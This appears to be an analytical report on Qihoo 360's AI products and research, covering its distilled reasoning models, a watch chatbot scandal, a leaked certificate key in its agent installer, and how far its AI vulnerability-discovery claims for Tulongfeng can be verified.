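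The arrangement suited both sides because the suppliers wanted users for their models and 360 had software on many Chinese computers. Zhou did not want each supplier to add its own plug-in to his browser, because he remembered how competing plug-ins had spoiled browsers in the early internet years. Building the choice of models into the browser also let 360 keep control of the customer and sell the models as part of a membership, which cost 216 yuan a year and included an AI office suite. Zhou argued that advertising might no longer cover the cost of such products, since suppliers charge for every use of a model.

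Critics call this "wrapping", or putting a company's own label on somebody else's AI. Zhou answered that wrapping can be shallow or deep. He considers it shallow to send a question to another company's model and display the reply, but deep to build the model into office software to do a particular task. He added that suppliers offer access to their models because they want others to build on them. 360 also presents the choice of models as an advantage for users, who can pick a suitable one for each task.

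Zhou is right that there is nothing shameful about building products on other companies' models, just as few companies that use electricity generate their own. The critics' point is stronger when 360 claims credit for the intelligence in its products, because an answer that impresses a user in AI Assistant may have come from Baidu's model. Relying on outside models also leaves 360 with less protection from competitors, since anyone can buy access to the same ones. The company has to rely instead on its software, its data and its existing users.

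At a product launch on 6 June 2024, Zhou demonstrated a tool that redraws part of a picture. He used it to redraw the breasts of a woman in ancient costume with the prompt "sexy", which drew public criticism as disrespectful to women. A creator known as DynamicWang then said the picture came from his own image model, AWPortrait, and that 360 had used it without permission. He asked for an apology and a symbolic one yuan, according to TechNode's *AI content creator accuses China's 360 Security of using his image* (2024).

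Liang Zhihui, a vice-president of 360, replied that DynamicWang had also wanted the company to buy his model at ten times its price, and that 360 was willing to go to court. DynamicWang answered that the purchase was optional and that his list price of 4,499 yuan was meant for small companies, not publicly traded ones. His complaint had some legal basis, because a Beijing court had already granted copyright in an AI-generated picture whose maker had shaped it through his prompts and settings. The dispute is more relevant to how carefully 360 prepared a launch than to the quality of its models.

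### Light-R1 and TinyR1

In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1, researchers at Qiyuan Tech published two sets of reasoning models under Qihoo 360's name. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. R1 has 671 billion parameters and is expensive to run, so the researchers wanted similar results from models with 32 billion or fewer.

Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Light-R1*, started their main model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They measured progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for school students, on which Qwen scored 16.6%. The training went as follows:

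1. They collected about a million mathematics questions with known answers and removed any that overlapped with the tests.
2. They let a small model try the questions and kept the ones it often got wrong. DeepSeek-R1 wrote solutions to these, and the researchers discarded the incorrect ones.
3. They trained Qwen to imitate about 76,000 of the solutions, which raised its score to 69.0%.
4. They trained it again on about 3,000 of the hardest questions, which R1 itself solved only some of the time. The score rose to 73.0%.
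5. They showed the model pairs of solutions, a correct one from R1 and a wrong one of its own, and trained it to favour the correct one. This brought it to 75.8%.
6. They merged several versions of the model into one, which reached 76.6%.

So 52 of the 60 points gained came in the third step, from copying R1's worked solutions. The remaining steps were 360's more original contribution, but they lowered the score on a test of graduate-level science from 64.3% to 61.8%. The whole procedure cost about 1,000 dollars, which is impressively cheap but also means that other laboratories could do the same.

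For a second version, the team started with a model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate R1 and trained it further on only the 3,000 hard questions. They also applied reinforcement learning to a 14-billion-parameter model of the same kind, which raised its AIME score from 72.3% to 74.0%.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TinyR1-32B-Preview*, worked with Peking University and began from the same 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They made three copies and trained one on mathematics, one on programming and one on science, again with solutions written largely by R1. Then they merged the copies. For each parameter, the procedure calculates a score from how much the new copy differs from the old one, and it adopts the new value only if that score is above a threshold:

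threshold = median score + λ × (75th percentile − 25th percentile)

The constant λ sets how cautiously the models are merged. The method is meant to take over only the changes that matter for a subject, so that learning to program does not damage the model's mathematics. Merging took 4 hours of graphics-processor time, against 740 for training a single model on all three subjects. The merged model was better than that single model at mathematics (78.1% against 75.3%), slightly better at programming and slightly worse at science, so most of the benefit was in time and money.

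| Model | Starting point | AIME 2024 (%) | Graduate-level science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek's own base model | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek's 32B imitation of R1 | Alibaba's Qwen | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Light-R1-32B | Alibaba's Qwen | 76.6 | 61.8 |
| Light-R1-32B-DS | DeepSeek's 32B imitation of R1 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| TinyR1-32B-Preview | DeepSeek's 32B imitation of R1 | 78.1 | 65.0 |

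360's researchers tested their own models, but the results are credible for several reasons. The researchers published the models, the training data and the code. Wen and colleagues averaged 64 attempts at each question, after finding that using 16 or fewer could shift a score by more than three points. They also reproduced DeepSeek's published results to within about 1.5 points. The AIME has only 30 questions, so the difference between 78.1% and R1's 79.8% is about half a question. R1 had a clearer lead in science, and also over TinyR1 in programming (65.9% against 61.6%).

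In May 2025 Zhou told a forum of Tsinghua University doctoral students that 360's small models were 1% to 10% of the usual size and kept more than 70% of the ability, Huanqiu's finance channel reported. TinyR1 did better than that on the three tests, with 91% to 98% of R1's scores at about 5% of its size. But the choice of tests favours TinyR1, because Sun and colleagues trained it for exactly these subjects, and they acknowledge that they left out many other tests. DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter model had also reached 87% to 91% of R1's scores before 360 modified it.

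In the same speech, Zhou called DeepSeek a "root technology" for the world's AI industry and credited open models with letting China catch up with the United States. 360's two projects illustrate his point. Alibaba supplied the original model, DeepSeek supplied the solutions used to train it, and 360's researchers added a low-cost, well-documented improvement. The projects are better evidence of skill than anything Zhou showed on stage in 2023, but they do not make 360 a rival to Alibaba or DeepSeek.

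## Do 360's AI products keep their promises of safety and security?

Two of 360's AI products, a children's watch and a packaged agent, failed in ways that a security company should have prevented, although no customer is known to have lost money or data. The company's record in finding vulnerabilities is better. It has found some real ones and earned a top score on a public test, but outsiders have confirmed only a small part of the totals that Zhou announces.

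### The children's watch

360 advertised an AI chatbot, AI drawing and AI cartoons on its children's watch. In August 2024 a parent in Henan province asked the chatbot whether Chinese people were the smartest in the world. According to RADII's *Tech Firm Qihoo 360 Faces Scandal Over Smartwatch’s Racist “AI Hallucination”*, the answer began by describing Chinese people as having small eyes, small noses and small eyebrows. It then suggested that China's "four great inventions" (paper, the compass, printing and gunpowder) might be made-up history, and credited Westerners with phones, computers, highways and skyscrapers. As the story spread, people filled the comments under Zhou's posts with demands for an apology. 360's shares fell 3.69% the next day.

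Zhou apologised on Weibo. He said the watch ran a May 2022 version of the chatbot, which lacked the company's newest model and answered by retrieving text from public web pages instead of using AI. 360 withdrew the watch from the market and said it would update the software before selling it again.

His explanation is plausible, because May 2022 was six months before ChatGPT and almost a year before 360 showed its own model. But it does not excuse 360. If the watch did not use AI to answer questions, 360 should not have advertised an AI chatbot. It also means that more than two years after writing the software, 360 was still selling parents a device that read unchecked web pages aloud to children.

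Zhou added, correctly, that even the latest AI cannot avoid hallucinations, which are false statements that a model invents. But on his own account, the watch had repeated an insult that somebody else had written. The way to prevent this is to choose sources carefully and screen the answers, and a company that runs a search engine could have done both in 2022. A newer model did not guarantee better behaviour either, since 360 Zhinao had come eleventh out of fourteen in the safety part of the Hong Kong researchers' test.

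Other companies have had similar trouble. iFlytek's shares fell 10% after people alleged that one of its devices had insulted Mao Zedong. RADII also reports that 360 denied security flaws in a watch in 2014 before admitting them. In 2024, by contrast, Zhou accepted the fault.

### Security Lobster and its private key

An agent like OpenClaw can open a person's files and operate their software, which makes it both useful and risky. 360 offered Security Lobster as a safe way to run such an agent, and Zhou promised that it would never leak passwords. Within days of the release, people found that the installer contained the private key for the product's web certificate.

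A certificate is a public document, signed by a company that browsers trust, that links a web address to its owner. When a browser connects to a site, the site uses the matching private key to produce a proof that only a holder of the key can make, and the browser checks the proof against the certificate. Anyone who copies the key can pose as the site if they can also redirect a user's connection to themselves. The key does not unlock customers' accounts or reveal the passwords stored on their computers.

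The first reports relied on screenshots, which are easy to fake. DomainTools, a company that studies internet infrastructure, obtained the certificate and the key and compared the modulus, a number that appears in both. The modulus is the product of two very large prime numbers, which are kept secret in the key and do not appear in the certificate. It is 2,048 binary digits long, or about 617 decimal digits, and the two copies matched exactly. That could not happen by chance, so the key was genuine.

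Accounts differ on the day 360 launched Security Lobster, but the faulty installer must have come out between 12 and 16 March 2026, even if 360 had announced the product earlier. The certificate in the installer became valid on 12 March, and 360 had replaced it with a new certificate and key by 16 March.

360 replied that the web address pointed only to the user's own machine and that it had revoked the certificate. DomainTools had assumed that the program used the address to reach 360's remote servers, which would have made the leak more serious. Its analysts did not establish that any live server used the certificate, and they thought a packaging process had most likely picked up a file by mistake.

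A point in favour of 360's version is that it explains why the key was in the installer. Some programs run a small web server on the user's computer so they can be controlled through a browser, and that server needs a private key. If Security Lobster worked this way, somebody at 360 may have included the key on purpose. It would still have been bad engineering, because giving every customer the same key meant it was no longer secret. The installer could have created a different key on each machine.

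The exposure was probably small. If 360's account is right, normal traffic between the user and the agent never left the computer, so an outsider had little to intercept. Some danger remained because the certificate covered every address in the product's part of 360's domain and would have stayed valid until April 2027. Revoking it matters more than replacing it, because issuing a new certificate does not cancel the old one. DomainTools considered misuse plausible in the days before the replacement but reported no case of it.

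Zhou's promise was therefore literally kept, since there is no sign that a customer's password leaked. It was still rash, because he was asking people to trust 360 with software that could read their files, and the company had failed to protect a secret of its own in the same package.

360 did useful work on the same technology that month by reporting vulnerabilities in OpenClaw itself. Fixing such flaws protects all OpenClaw users, not only 360's customers. According to TechBullion, the company also ran an automated audit of OpenClaw and ten products derived from it, and reported 23 flaws.

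By June, Zhou was much more cautious about the lobster. 王 reported in *当漏洞正被AI重新定价 360想打造中国版Mythos* that 360 had decided to leave it out of Nano WORK, its AI platform for offices. Zhou's reasons were that the limits of safe behaviour were uncertain and that such an agent could get stuck in a loop and use tens of millions of tokens without producing a reliable result. He called it highly dangerous to let agents that reason freely into a company's internal network, because nobody can foresee which tools they will choose or what they will do with them. 王 concluded that businesses were more likely to adopt agents that follow a set workflow within fixed permissions.

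This is good advice, and a company that sells agents gives up some sales by offering it. But it is hard to reconcile with the confidence expressed in March, because most people who install an agent at home lack the staff a business has to restrict it and watch what it does.

### The Tianfu Cup claims

360's team won the 2026 Tianfu Cup, a major Chinese hacking contest that returned that year after a break. The company said a system of cooperating agents had contributed to about half of the vulnerabilities its team found there. It said the system had found close to 1,000 vulnerabilities in total, more than 50 of them severe. They were in Windows, Microsoft Office, Android, OpenClaw and various internet-connected devices.

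The phrase "contributed to" could describe an agent that found a flaw alone or one that saved a human expert an hour's reading. it-daily's *AI vulnerability scanning* notes that the leader of the winning team called AI the "core engine" and that the third-place team made a similar claim. So 360 was probably not exaggerating when it said AI had become important to this work, but it was not the only team using it.

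Eugenio Benincasa, who researches Chinese cybersecurity at ETH Zurich, examined these claims in his April post for Natto Thoughts. SecurityWeek gives the details of two of the flaws:

- 360 said that its agent had needed only minutes to find a critical flaw in Office that had gone unnoticed for about eight years. TechBullion reports that Microsoft's security team acknowledged 360 for an eight-year-old flaw of this kind.
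- 360 also claimed a flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft credits that discovery to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea.

The Windows case counts against 360, but it does not prove that the company made up the discovery. Two teams can find the same flaw independently, and software makers normally credit whoever reports it to them. 360 could settle the matter by publishing dated evidence of its own work.

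Benincasa thought that 360's abilities were significant but closer to Big Sleep's than to Mythos's. Big Sleep is a Google system that assists with vulnerability research but does not run the whole process on its own. On this view, 360 had built a powerful assistant for experts, which is less than Zhou claimed two months later.

Benincasa also argued that the technical comparison may not matter most. Chinese law requires companies and researchers to report vulnerabilities to government agencies before disclosing them publicly, and he believes this passes the work of the country's best researchers to state intelligence. If he is right, 360's system could be very valuable to the state even if the company has overstated some of its results, since fifty severe flaws would be useful even if the other 950 were trivial. The reporting requirement also complicates the promise of safety for people outside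 China, because 360's discovery of a flaw in Windows does not protect them until Microsoft learns of the flaw and fixes it.

### Tulongfeng and Mythos

On 24 June 2026 Zhou presented Tulongfeng and said that it matched the American model Mythos at finding vulnerabilities and surpassed it in some respects. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that 360 called Mythos a strategic capability that China could not do without. Reuters could not verify the company's claims.

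The totals have grown quickly since the spring:

| Date in 2026 | Vulnerabilities claimed | Confirmed by authorities | Confirmed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Close to 1,000 | No figure | – |
| 24 June | 3,432 | 105 | 3.1% |
| 2 September | More than 10,000 | 212 | About 2% |
| Late October | More than 15,000 | No figure | – |

The June figures come from CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026), and the September figures come from company publicity that Caijing carried. Between June and September, 360 added at least 6,500 finds to its total but only 107 confirmations, so the total grew much faster than the evidence for it.

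The remaining finds may still be real, even though only a low share has been confirmed. Checking a report takes an expert's time, and a system of agents can produce reports faster than people can read them. Software makers also tend to keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it, which can take months. CBINEWS describes the 105 as flaws that regulators had confirmed to be high-risk, so the figure may leave out less serious ones that reviewers accepted. 360 says Tulongfeng tests each suspected flaw in an isolated environment and counts only those it can show to be real.

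The 3% is therefore a minimum. Estimating the true share would require knowing how many reports the authorities examined and rejected. If they accepted 105 out of 110, the other finds deserve a good deal of trust, but if they accepted 105 out of 2,000, the total is mostly invalid. Even genuine finds can include duplicates and faults too minor to be useful to an attacker.

Confirmation from the software makers would be more useful, because they know their own code and have no reason to flatter 360. Zhou said at the launch that Microsoft had recognised three of Tulongfeng's finds: a five-year-old Windows kernel flaw, an eight-year-old Office flaw and a ten-year-old Excel flaw. Three good finds are an achievement for any research team, but they cannot support a claim of equality with Mythos.

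Zhou's admission that Chinese base models were 20% to 30% behind made that claim harder to believe. He argued that China could not wait for the models to catch up. According to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”*, he contrasted the American reliance on a single genius hacker with 360's professional team. Its agents divide the work of identifying which parts of a program are most at risk, following data through the code, testing what they find and reviewing their own performance.

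The "20% to 30%" figure is hard to interpret without a test to support it, but the argument is reasonable. Searching for vulnerabilities consists of many small tasks whose results a computer can check, so a weaker model can make up for some of its mistakes by trying again. Extra attempts help less when finding a flaw requires an idea the model never generates.

### The same test for Anthropic

Anthropic's public record looked similar in April 2026. The company said that Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities on its own, but critics cited by SecurityWeek pointed out that the public catalogue of known flaws credited only a few dozen to Anthropic. It credited just one to Project Glasswing, the programme through which selected organisations use Mythos to secure their software. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "a few dozen" means about 40, the confirmed share was at most 2%. Anyone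 who dismisses 360's total because only 3% of it was confirmed would have to dismiss Anthropic's too.

Anthropic has stronger support from outsiders. Mozilla said Mythos had helped it find more than 270 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which is more than the total that Chinese authorities had verified for 360 by September. The security company Palo Alto Networks also reported a significant improvement in its own searches. Both organisations used the model on their own software and described the results themselves, and 360 has no outside support on that scale.

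Even so, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit vulnerabilities but an unclear practical gain in discovering them. Zhou says 360 has matched Mythos at discovery, so he was comparing Tulongfeng with Mythos on the ability for which the evidence is weaker.

### Evidence since June

The best new evidence for Tulongfeng is its result on CyberGym. According to 中金在线's *刷新世界记录！360图龙锋以99.4%漏洞挖掘成功率登顶CyberGym* (2026), Tulongfeng attempted all 1,507 tasks three times in October and succeeded on 99.27%, 99.47% and 99.40% of them. It failed about nine tasks per run, which put 360 ahead of entries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

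The article's headline wrongly calls this a success rate for discovering vulnerabilities. In each CyberGym task, the system receives a description of a known flaw and the unrepaired code, and has to show that the flaw is real. Finding a new flaw means searching a large program without knowing whether it contains one. The flaws in the test are also old and public, so some may have been in a model's training data. A system that scores 99% is clearly good at understanding and checking faulty code, but the score does not show how many of the 15,000 claimed discoveries are genuine.

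NSFOCUS, another Chinese security company, had earlier led the CyberGym ranking with 95.02%, using a general model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. This supports Zhou's argument that good organisation can make up for a weaker base model. It also suggests that 360's advantage is smaller than he implies, since a competitor came within about 66 tasks of 360's score using a model it had not built. With scores this close to 100%, CyberGym can no longer distinguish well between the best systems.

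Also in October, Tulongfeng became the first product to pass an assessment of vulnerability-finding agents by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. 人民邮电报's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026) lists twelve requirements in four areas: the variety of software that a product can examine, the difficulty of the tasks, the degree of automation and the accuracy of the results. The institute found that others could verify and reproduce Tulongfeng's findings. This is more relevant to the question of false reports than CyberGym is. But the assessment was pass-or-fail, and 360 was in the first group to take it, so it does not show how Tulongfeng compares with Mythos or later Chinese products.

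徐 (2026), in *以AI技术赋能全球漏洞治理，360图龙锋入选世界互联网大会实践案例*, reported in November that the World Internet Conference had selected Tulongfeng as one of its example projects. Zhou chairs that organisation's AI committee, so the endorsement is not very independent, although there is no evidence that he influenced the choice. Huanqiu reported that on 1 December a Beijing conference on the use of AI in industry also included the system among its example applications.

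The customers could eventually provide better evidence than either honour. 360 says more than 500 companies have connected to Tulongfeng for security tests, including the operating-system makers Kylin and UnionTech and the business-software company Kingdee. It also says the system has found flaws in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two programs that write software. All of these companies can check 360's reports against their own code, and any of them could publish how many of the flaws were real, as Mozilla did for Mythos.
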